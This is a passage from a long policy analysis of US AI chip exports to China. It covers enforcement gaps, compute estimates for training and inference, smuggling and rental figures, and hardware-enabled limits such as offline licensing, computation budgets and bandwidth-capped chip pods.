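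Two weeks is too short to tell how well the rule will work, but suppliers' fear of breaking it changed Chinese access to chips without any technical check on where the chips were.

One large gap is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). A location check would not flag the chips in those data centres, because they would never have left the country.

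### Military customers and civilian models

Sales inside China raise the same difficulty when the seller's main worry is the armed forces. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of 150,000 advanced chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to the search company Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they accounted for 31 per cent of the chips approved for China in that period.

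Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies, and questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review. But the figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released are for approvals, and it is unclear how many of those chips Nvidia and AMD shipped. They are better evidence of which buyers Commerce was willing to approve than of what the Chinese armed forces have obtained.

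Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself stop a company from buying American chips. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's dealings with the companies on it, while the January rule has a separate ban on military end users. Commerce could therefore approve a sale to Tencent without breaking its rule, as long as it did not consider Tencent a military end user. Commerce responded to the criticism by saying that the January rule sets significant extra security requirements that applicants must meet before it will consider them case by case.

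None of the four companies immediately responded to Reuters. When the Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, the company called the decision a mistake and said it was not a military company or supplier. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Huang has claimed the Chinese armed forces will not use American chips.

Suppose Tencent promised that its H200s would not be used for military work. Tencent runs a large cloud business, so many outside customers might share a single data centre. An inspector could count every chip and confirm every serial number without learning whose programs had run on them. A military research institute could rent time through an ordinary-looking company, and Tencent might not know.

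IFP's attempt to check an earlier promise shows how indirect the evidence can be. US rules forbid the use of certain chips in Chinese "supercomputers" above a set level of performance. IFP suspected that Tencent had broken this rule with its H20s, but it could not inspect the data centre. It used what Tencent had published about a model called Hunyuan-Large to estimate that training on a cluster small enough to comply would have taken at least four months. Tencent had not disclosed the actual time, but IFP judged that it had probably used a larger cluster. IFP also calculated that the three buyers of the 1.3 million H20s would need about 500 separate data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 of the chips, to stay within the rule.

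This reasoning is sensible, and according to IFP the US government soon told Nvidia that the H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. But the reasoning established only a probability, and it relied on details Tencent had published about its model. A weapons laboratory would be unlikely to publish such details.

The Chinese military could also benefit even if the buyer fully kept its promise. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, including the military. Another company could train a similar model on licensed H200s for purely commercial reasons and publish it, and the military could then run it on Chinese-made chips. Huang's claim about what the military will buy would be correct, but American chips would still have helped it.

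### How supporters of conditional sale can reply

Supporters can point out that diversion does a great deal of harm. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, many times the number of H200s that had arrived under licence.

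The estimate is uncertain. Nanos and colleagues rely partly on private data and partly on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap exists because China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where it shipped them. The category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer that many are AI servers because of their high average price, which is $350,000 to $450,000 for those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia.

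Even if the true number is much smaller, smuggling has probably given China more computing power than licensed H200 sales have so far. That is a good reason to adopt location checks, but it supports selling chips to China only if the sale and the checks must be adopted together and China would lose more smuggled chips than it would gain from the sale.

Supporters can also reply that verification can cover more than location. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests metering, which would record a chip's work in enough detail to reveal a breach without exposing the owner's data. It also describes ways to restrict the chip itself. A manufacturer could sell chips in fixed sets that work only with one another, so the owner could not combine thousands of them into a training cluster, or it could limit how fast chips exchange data. Under offline licensing, a chip would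 stop or slow down unless it received a fresh signed permission. These restrictions would change what a buyer gets from a chip, which the critics' argument assumes verification cannot do. But some of them may need years of research before they are secure, so a seller deciding whether to ship H200s now cannot yet rely on them.

The critics' standard of safety can also be challenged, because it would rule out almost every sale and US policy does not follow it. The November rule lets Chinese companies rent the equivalent of several hundred H200s from a single data centre, and more for recommendation systems. Tracking a licensed chip does not reduce how much it helps the rival, but if the seller will accept helping the rival to some extent, a small enough sale could be safe even without tracking. The safety of a larger sale depends on how much computing power the chips would add to what the rival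 already has.

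## How much would the chips add to a rival's computing power?

Training depends mainly on how fast a chip does arithmetic. Inference depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip's processor and its memory. This is because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must keep rereading the model's numbers to do so. A chip can be good at one job and poor at the other, so the table compares the H200 with three alternatives on both.

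| Chip | Arithmetic speed (trillion FLOP per second, 8-bit) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Approximate price | Speed per $1,000 | Bandwidth per $1,000 (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 300 | 4.0 | $12,000 | 25 | 330 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,980 | 4.8 | $27,000 | 73 | 180 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 8.0 | $40,000 | 113 | 200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 4.0 | $20,000 | 50 | 200 |

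The prices are rough. Chinese customers reportedly ordered H200s at about $27,000 each, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The B300 and Ascend prices come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It had to assume the price of the Ascend, which is Huawei's chip. The H20 price is the average for the 1.3 million H20s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had on order in 2025.

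The H200 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20, the best Nvidia chip China could previously buy, but moves data only about 20 per cent faster. Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China therefore helped Chinese training much more than inference.

The H200 looks weak beside Nvidia's Blackwell chips one for one, but fairly competitive per dollar. The Institute for Progress calculated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that a Chinese laboratory could use H200s to build a training supercomputer as powerful as the best American ones for about 50 per cent more money, part of which the state would probably pay. The main exception is work at 4-bit precision, which stores each number in less space but makes the arithmetic less exact. The B300, a Blackwell chip, triples its speed at 4 bits, while the H200 has no 4-bit hardware, so the H200 has only about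 a fifth of the B300's training performance per dollar at that precision. In December 2025 there was little sign that leading laboratories trained large models at 4-bit precision.

Huawei's chip looks competitive for inference based on its specifications, but much depends on the software that keeps thousands of chips busy. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after the run failed, even with help from Huawei engineers. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that a GB300, the server version of the B300, does eight to ten times as much training work as an Ascend 950DT, though its arithmetic is only about five times as fast. For inference, they estimate that it does about three times as much work.

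The H200's advantage over Chinese chips may not last. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with the Ascend 960, which would be about as fast as the H200. The 960 was due in late 2027, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version forward by three quarters. Huawei also admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. So by the end of 2027, the main attraction of American chips of this class could be their larger supply.

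### What 100,000 chips could train

At 16-bit precision, and again at 40 per cent of top speed for 90 days, 100,000 H200s would do

100,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

As of mid-2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same 100,000 H200s would need nearly five months to match it. Newer American models have probably used more. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that Anthropic's Mythos used about 10^27 FLOP, based on the number of chips a leading company could devote to a three-month run in late 2025. A run of that size would take the H200s almost ten months. The estimate is informal, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about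 fivefold a year since 2020.

Chinese training runs are much smaller. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation, in FLOP, as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token, often a small fraction of the total. LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, and it trained on 35 trillion tokens. From these figures, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that its training took about 10^25 FLOP. They estimate about 2.4 × 10^25 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, assuming it used as much text as LongCat, because Moonshot has not disclosed the amount. The 100,000 H200s could repeat LongCat's run in three days and Kimi K3's in a week.

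A sale of this size would therefore let one Chinese company train a model with more than ten times the computation used for Kimi K3, the country's best-known recent model, though still less than the largest American training runs use. Or it could let a dozen companies each try to train a model comparable to Kimi K3.

This calculation leaves out the 8-bit precision that developers now often use for training, which could nearly double the total, and the breakdowns and restarts that would reduce it. The buyer would also have to put all 100,000 chips at one site, or at several closely linked sites, and find the electricity to run them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computation in a whole development programme, with the rest going on experiments, smaller trial models and later refinement. If so, developing a model like Kimi K3 from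 scratch would occupy the chips for at least five weeks.

### What 75,000 chips could run

In inference, a model does about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters, close to Kimi K3's 104 billion, needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Chips usually achieve a smaller share of their top speed in inference than in training, so suppose they manage 20 per cent:

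75,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.2 ÷ (2 × 10^11 FLOP per token) ≈ 74 million tokens per second.

An AI agent producing 50 tokens per second writes much faster than a person types. Seventy-four million tokens per second would run about 1.5 million such agents day and night.

This estimate gives only a rough scale, because it assumes that arithmetic is the limit when memory often is. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 H200s before any conversations were stored, so 75,000 chips could hold fewer than 4,000 copies. Agents also spend much of their time reading documents and code, which uses computation without producing output. But they often wait for other software to respond, which leaves the chips free for other work.

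People who only chat with a model use far fewer tokens than agents do. At the same rate, 100,000 H200s could give 800 million people about 10,000 tokens each per day, enough for a good deal of conversation. An agent would use that many in three and a half minutes. A given stock of chips can therefore look huge or modest depending on whether the buyer runs a chatbot or sets agents to work on software, research or hacking.

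### Estimates for the whole policy

The January rule limits exports of each chip model to half of its sales to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* assumes those sales are a little under two million, which would allow China about 890,000 chips. It then compares different quantities of chips with known data centres and estimates how many tokens each chip could produce.

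IAPS finds that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, about as many as OpenAI reported. With 280,000, it could match the computing power that Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Tennessee, had in March 2026. All 890,000 would raise China's total processing power by over 250 per cent relative to IAPS's projected baseline for 2026, and inference capacity would grow even more because of the H200's memory.

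The percentage depends heavily on that baseline. For 890,000 H200s to be a 250 per cent increase, the baseline must be equivalent to only about 350,000 H200s. That is much less than most estimates of the chips China already uses, and is close to the top of an older Institute for Progress forecast of Huawei's 2026 output. David Feith, a critic of the sales, quotes that forecast as 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, or roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H200s. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is more than twice the top of that range. If it is right, the full 890,000 chips would roughly double Huawei's output for the year rather than more than triple it.

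The comparison with Colossus 2 is also out of date. In November, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put Huawei's big data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Together, these figures imply that Colossus 2 had the equivalent of well over a million H100s by then, around four times the number of chips IAPS equated it with in March. The H100 and H200 have the same processor, so they count equally here. A Chinese company that put all 890,000 H200s in one data centre would still have had less computing power than Colossus 2.

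The Institute for Progress instead estimated the American lead. It projected that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Its nine scenarios vary how much China buys, whether chipmakers can expand supply, and whether American companies make good use of 4-bit arithmetic. The smallest leads assume that China buys a great many chips. The rule's cap would prevent some of those purchases, and few of the chips had arrived by December 2026.

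Chip sales could also shrink the American lead by leaving the United States with less computing power. The Institute for Progress calculated in March that making 100,000 new H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's faster B200s, because both use the same scarce memory. The United States would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia had an estimated 950,000 H200s in stock that month, and the institute found only weak evidence that selling those would deprive American customers.

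Tech Buzz China and Cunningham are more sceptical that American chips determine which models China can build. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without ever having to return to an earlier version of the model, a claim they find technically plausible. They estimate that 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in 90 days, and that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of that class, available for much of a year, could support the whole programme. They think export controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models rather than whether they can build them.

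That is good evidence that China can train a strong model without H200s, but weaker evidence that the H200s would add little. By the earlier calculation, about 7,800 of them could complete the same run in 90 days, though that figure, unlike the Huawei one, doesn't allow for breakdowns. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and laboratories also want them for inference. Training a few models the size of Kimi K3 on Chinese chips seems feasible, but training one the size of Grok 4 would take about twenty times as much computation as Kimi K3.

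### What China has without the sale

All these estimates start with gross supply, the computing power of the chips sold. The uplift is smaller than gross supply if the buyer would have found some of that power elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 count of the chips available to Chinese companies, gives the following figures in H100 equivalents.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate | 90 per cent range |
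|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A colleague of the author separately estimated how much computation Chinese models must be using, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk warns that both estimates could be wrong and agree only by coincidence. Adding 890,000 H200s would increase this total by about a third, and adding 100,000 would increase it by under 4 per cent.

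The smuggling estimate may be low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the figure at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method starts with the nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, then adjusts up for undetected schemes and down for false or failed ones. The other uses reporting on the black market inside China to estimate roughly how many dealers there are and how much each sells. The two methods agree fairly well, but the range is wide because nobody knows whether investigators catch a tenth of smuggling or most of it.

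Rented chips are the hardest to count. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese laboratories could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data abroad.

Chinese production of AI chips is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together, the 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the computing power Epoch expects from Nvidia. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and another third or so depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile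 to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might still make only about a million H100 equivalents in 2028.

Processors are less of a problem than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that if China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. If Chinese companies solved the memory problem sooner than expected, domestic output could rise quickly. Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, far below its estimate for Nvidia in 2028.

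Suppose Nvidia sells China 100,000 H200s, and the buyers cancel plans to obtain 20,000 smuggled chips and rent 30,000 in Malaysia, all of similar power. Huawei sells everything it can make in either case. The gross supply is 100,000 chips, but the uplift is 50,000 because the other 50,000 replace chips the buyers would have used anyway.

If the November rule on remote access works, the buyers could not have rented the 30,000 anyway, and the uplift from the same sale rises to 80,000. If location checks also end the smuggling, it rises to 100,000. Closing these other routes leaves China with less computing power in total than it would have under lax enforcement, but each licensed chip then adds more. Good tracking of smuggled chips is therefore, if anything, a reason to be stricter about licensed ones.

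Chips sold legally could replace many that a rival would otherwise smuggle or rent. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, point out that a company may prefer to own chips because owning can be cheaper than renting and less exposed to changes in policy. Nobody has measured how many smuggled or rented chips an H200 sale would replace, so published figures for the effect of sales are closer to the total computing power supplied than to the amount added to what the rival would otherwise have.

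### Would sales keep China dependent on American chips?

Supporters of chip sales say the estimate should include long-term effects. Jensen Huang and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have argued that if Nvidia leaves China, Huawei will take its customers, use the revenue to develop better chips and eventually compete with American companies around the world. If Nvidia stays, Chinese developers will keep writing software for its chips and find it hard to switch to another company's. On this view, a sale adds to China's computing power now but reduces what China can make for itself later.

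Selling Nvidia chips to China could plausibly slow Huawei's progress. Nvidia's software, CUDA, improved partly because leading AI companies ran demanding work on its chips and exposed faults that Nvidia could fix. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, and notes that export controls help by pushing more of their work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend, and Meituan worked out how to train on tens of thousands of weaker accelerators. Both companies would have had less reason to do this with an unlimited supply of Nvidia's H200s.

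Huang's defenders add that comparisons of single chips underrate Huawei. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that China may not need chips as good as Nvidia's if it can link enough weaker ones into large systems. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 linked chips in late 2026, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems. But the chips in Huawei's system cannot all exchange data at full speed at once, as those in Nvidia's rack can, so the system's performance depends on careful software and the type of work.

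Critics reply that Huawei does not need protection from competition when it already sells everything it can make. If memory supply limits Huawei's output, an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's computing power without displacing a Huawei chip. The Institute for Progress makes this argument and also says that Beijing can guarantee customers for Huawei whatever Washington does. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese regulators approved some imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. They conclude that H200s may be a stopgap while Chinese factories expand.

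The sales record of the American H20 chip favours the critics. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. Huawei's AI chip business still grew quickly in the same period, and it had supplied about 1.25 million of its two main models by early 2026. Huawei might have grown faster without the H20 sales.

Nvidia's later decline in China is harder to interpret. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected foreign suppliers to keep about a tenth of the market. Sellers can blame American restrictions for the decline, while critics can point to Beijing's push for self-reliance.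 Both probably contributed, and market shares alone can't show how much each mattered.

Buyers also come to depend on a supplier only if its supply is steady, and the stops and starts in H20 and H200 sales gave Chinese companies good reason to develop an alternative.

The sellers' argument could become stronger towards the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a bottleneck from 2028. Huawei might then be able to make more chips than it could easily sell in competition with Nvidia, so American sales could take business from it. That is a reason to reconsider the question in 2028, but it does little to justify adding to China's computing power in 2026.

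### What limits Chinese laboratories now?

More chips help a laboratory only if it is short of them. Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage their critical bottleneck, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). They have an interest in saying so, but the prices they pay support the claim. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and in one case a broker sold about $50 million worth for $103 million. Companies would hardly pay that much if talent or data were their main constraint.

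The leading firms do not seem short of talent, since Kimi K3 and LongCat both rely on intricate engineering to get more from limited hardware. Money may be a tighter constraint. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some therefore could not afford 100,000 H200s, which would cost $2.7 billion before buildings and power.

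Kimi K3 is the best evidence that computing power is not decisive. It came close to the leading American models with perhaps a twentieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Efficient design explains part of that, and distillation may explain some of the rest, if Kratsios's allegation was right. A laboratory that trains on a stronger model's outputs can skip much of the trial and error that produced that model. Extra chips would then do less to improve its next model, and would not by themselves take it past the model it copied. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much each factor contributed.

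The shortage also affects some kinds of work more than others. According to the transcript of a leaked investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder said the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that these could plausibly handle the company's current paid inference and much of the refinement of its models after initial training. But DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. If that is typical, Chinese laboratories are shortest of computing power for such runs, which is where the H200 most improves on the H20.

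## Could built-in limits on use cap what a rival can do?

Limits on use built into chips could answer the critics' claim that verification cannot change what a rival can do with licensed chips. Two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed such limits in January 2024.

The subtitle of RAND's working paper, as recorded in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" from the export rules on advanced chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggested that the Commerce Department reward companies for adding secure limits, for example by refusing fewer licences for lower-risk customers in China. That December, CNAS (2024) proposed exempting exported chips from new restrictions if they had an agreed set of security features.

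### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip needs a licence, a small signed file from a regulator, to keep running. The chip's owner can request licences by email and load them by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Nvidia already licenses some of its software this way. Customers with disconnected data centres download the licences from a website and upload them to their own servers.

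Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a detailed design that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip then does the following:

1. On starting up, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware.
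2. It looks for a licence with its own ID, a valid signature from the regulator, and a higher serial number than any it has used before.
3. If it finds none, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

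Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about six days on a chip running at 1.8 billion cycles per second. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND's less drastic version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance, and RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features.

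A remote "stop" command would be simpler, but the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block it. With expiring licences, the regulator only has to withhold the next one. Smuggled chips would soon stop working, unless somebody obtained licences for them by deception. The regulator could also refuse to renew a lawful buyer's licences, for example if it learned that Tencent had rented its H200s to a weapons laboratory. The chips would keep running until Tencent had used up its current licences and any it had saved. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators require signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

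Short licences would let the regulator react faster, but they cause practical problems. The most secure place to record used licences may be a set of one-way fuses on the chip, and Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, 60 fuses would last five years with monthly licences but little more than a year with weekly ones. A chip also loses its remaining allowance when it powers down. An honest owner whose power failed on the second day of a monthly licence would lose four weeks of use, and the regulator would have to decide whether to believe the owner and issue a replacement.

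A licence for a month of clock cycles doesn't restrict what the chip computes. The buyer could use the month for weather forecasting or for training a frontier model.

### What a computation budget would allow

A regulator could instead limit the number of operations a chip performs. RAND thought a licence system could use the counters for floating-point operations (FLOP) already in Nvidia's H100. Ansari notes that these counters were built for debugging and are too easy to interfere with. The H200 has the same processor.

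Suppose each licence allows an H200 to do 10^21 FLOP, and the chip runs at 40 per cent of its top speed:

10^21 FLOP ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

A monthly allowance of 10^21 FLOP seems reasonable for a busy chip. But a company with 100,000 H200s would get 10^26 FLOP a month without any chip exceeding its allowance. That is about four times the estimated training computation of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

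The regulator could try a smaller budget. At the 20 per cent of top speed assumed earlier for inference, an H200 serving users day and night would need only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP a month, so a budget of that size would not hurt an honest inference business. But the company could use it to train at full speed for the first half of each month, which would give it 5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for two models like Kimi K3.

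To hold the whole fleet of 100,000 chips to 10^25 FLOP a month, the regulator would have to limit each chip to 10^20 FLOP a month, which is less than three days of training. The company would get only as much use from the fleet as from 10,000 unrestricted chips, so it would do better to buy 10,000 unrestricted chips instead, and the seller would not need the licences. Even with this limit, the fleet could perform 10^26 FLOP in ten months.

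A budget for each chip applies equally to 100,000 chips doing separate jobs and 100,000 chips training one model. To treat the two cases differently, a limit also has to govern how the chips work together.

### Keeping chips in small groups

RAND's other mechanism, the fixed set, addresses this by having the seller assign each chip to a small group, or pod. Chips exchange data quickly within their pod but only slowly with anything outside it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser alternative, an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or on the total bandwidth between them.

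Encryption could enforce the grouping. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a scheme in which a small security processor beside each AI chip encrypts everything the chip sends and gives the key only to approved recipients. An unapproved chip could receive the data but not read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fastest links would take about 3 per cent of its computing power.

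Limiting chips to small groups hinders training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a pod of 128 H200s as an example. At the usual 40 per cent utilisation, such a pod could do about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. Training a model like Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which took about 10^25 FLOP, would take the pod more than six years. To train it faster, a developer would have to make many pods work on the same model.

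In ordinary training, each group of chips works through different examples and, after every step, averages its adjustments to the model with those of the other groups. A step may take only seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustments from one step take up about 2 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Sending them once over a link of 1 gigabyte per second would take 33 minutes.

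The 1 gigabyte per second figure comes from a proposal that Ansari traces to a BIS request for comment. The limit's effect depends heavily on whether it applies to the pod or to each chip. If all 128 chips had their own link at that speed, they could split the 2 terabytes and send it in 16 seconds. Ansari reviewed the literature in April 2026 and found no published quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training while still permitting legitimate work.

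Inference needs much less communication, because the pod only has to receive prompts and send answers. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that develops chip verification, considers a 72-chip Blackwell pod running a very large model. At full speed, the pod could read about 450,000 tokens per second, which is less than 2 megabytes of text. The company proposes capping each pod at 125 megabytes per second, which would leave room even for work with many images.

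In its brief, Lucid Computing estimates that this cap, together with a router that sends each request to a random pod, would make a model with 60 trillion parameters at least 350 times as expensive to train. A model of that size, which the company puts at ten times the current frontier, would not fit in one pod. The pods would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token, and the router would send most of them to the wrong pod. Lucid Computing has not yet built the system or tested it against attacks, and it used Anthropic's Claude to produce the estimates. It also acknowledges that the increase could fall to about 25 times if the owner could choose which pods sit behind which router.

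For sales to China, the main gap is models that fit in a single pod, which the brief does not claim to stop anyone from training. At the brief's figure of 8 bytes per parameter, a copy of Kimi K3 in training would fill about 22 of the pod's 30 terabytes of fast memory. The design would therefore work less well against a company trying to catch up with the current frontier than against one trying to go well beyond it.

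### Training across slow links

Researchers have been finding ways to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging adjustments with the others. Developers also compress the adjustments. A 2025 version lets the chips keep training while data is in transit, and a 2026 version works despite failures and with mixed types of chip.

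Distributed training has improved quickly. Ansari describes start-ups training models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A later model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the model's developers compressed the adjustments 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing rather than waiting for data.

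Rahman, of the AI safety non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used such results to model a developer with two years to finish, whose sites each have the computing power of at most 16 H100s and connect to each other at 100 megabits per second. The table shows the cheapest hardware for several targets. The last column gives the size of an efficient run in a normal data centre that would produce an equally good model.

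| Target (FLOP) | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent normal run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At 10^25 FLOP, slow links roughly triple the cost, which a determined company could afford. The penalty grows with scale because copies of the model diverge when many sites train separately, and because each site has too little memory for a model of the right size, so the developer trains a small model for too long. In the largest case, 75,000 H100s would take two years to produce a model about as good as one from a training run slightly smaller than Kimi K3's. By the arithmetic used for the H200, the same chips could do that run in just over eight days without the limits.

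So Rahman's limits can badly hurt a very large run, even with the latest methods. But they are far stricter than the limits proposed for exported chips. The proposed pods of 128 chips are eight times the size of Rahman's sites, and the proposed links of 1 gigabyte per second are 80 times as fast. Rahman finds that costs rise much more slowly when the sites are larger, but gives no figure for pods of this kind. A hardware limit also has to hold for the life of the chip, and methods can improve in that time. When Covenant-72B appeared, Rahman raised the compression assumed in the model from 16-fold to 150-fold.

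*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets among its tools for pausing AI development, but Ansari quotes its warning that the long-term value of such limits is "increasingly questionable". *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that export controls remain relevant despite advances in distributed training. That seems right for controls on quantity, since a company that spreads its chips across many sites still has to buy them.

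Reinforcement learning is another weakness of such limits. The model attempts problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation is inference, used to generate the attempts. Separate pods can do this work and send back only text and scores. They need the updated model from time to time, but a pod could download all of Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, in 47 minutes over a link of 1 gigabyte per second. Rahman also considers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen examples) easier to spread across sites than the initial training. A company could improve published weights, such as Kimi K3's, without doing a large initial training run on the restricted chips.

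### Rules that can change after the sale

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a more ambitious design. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the rules without permanently disabling the chip, and that the authorities be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

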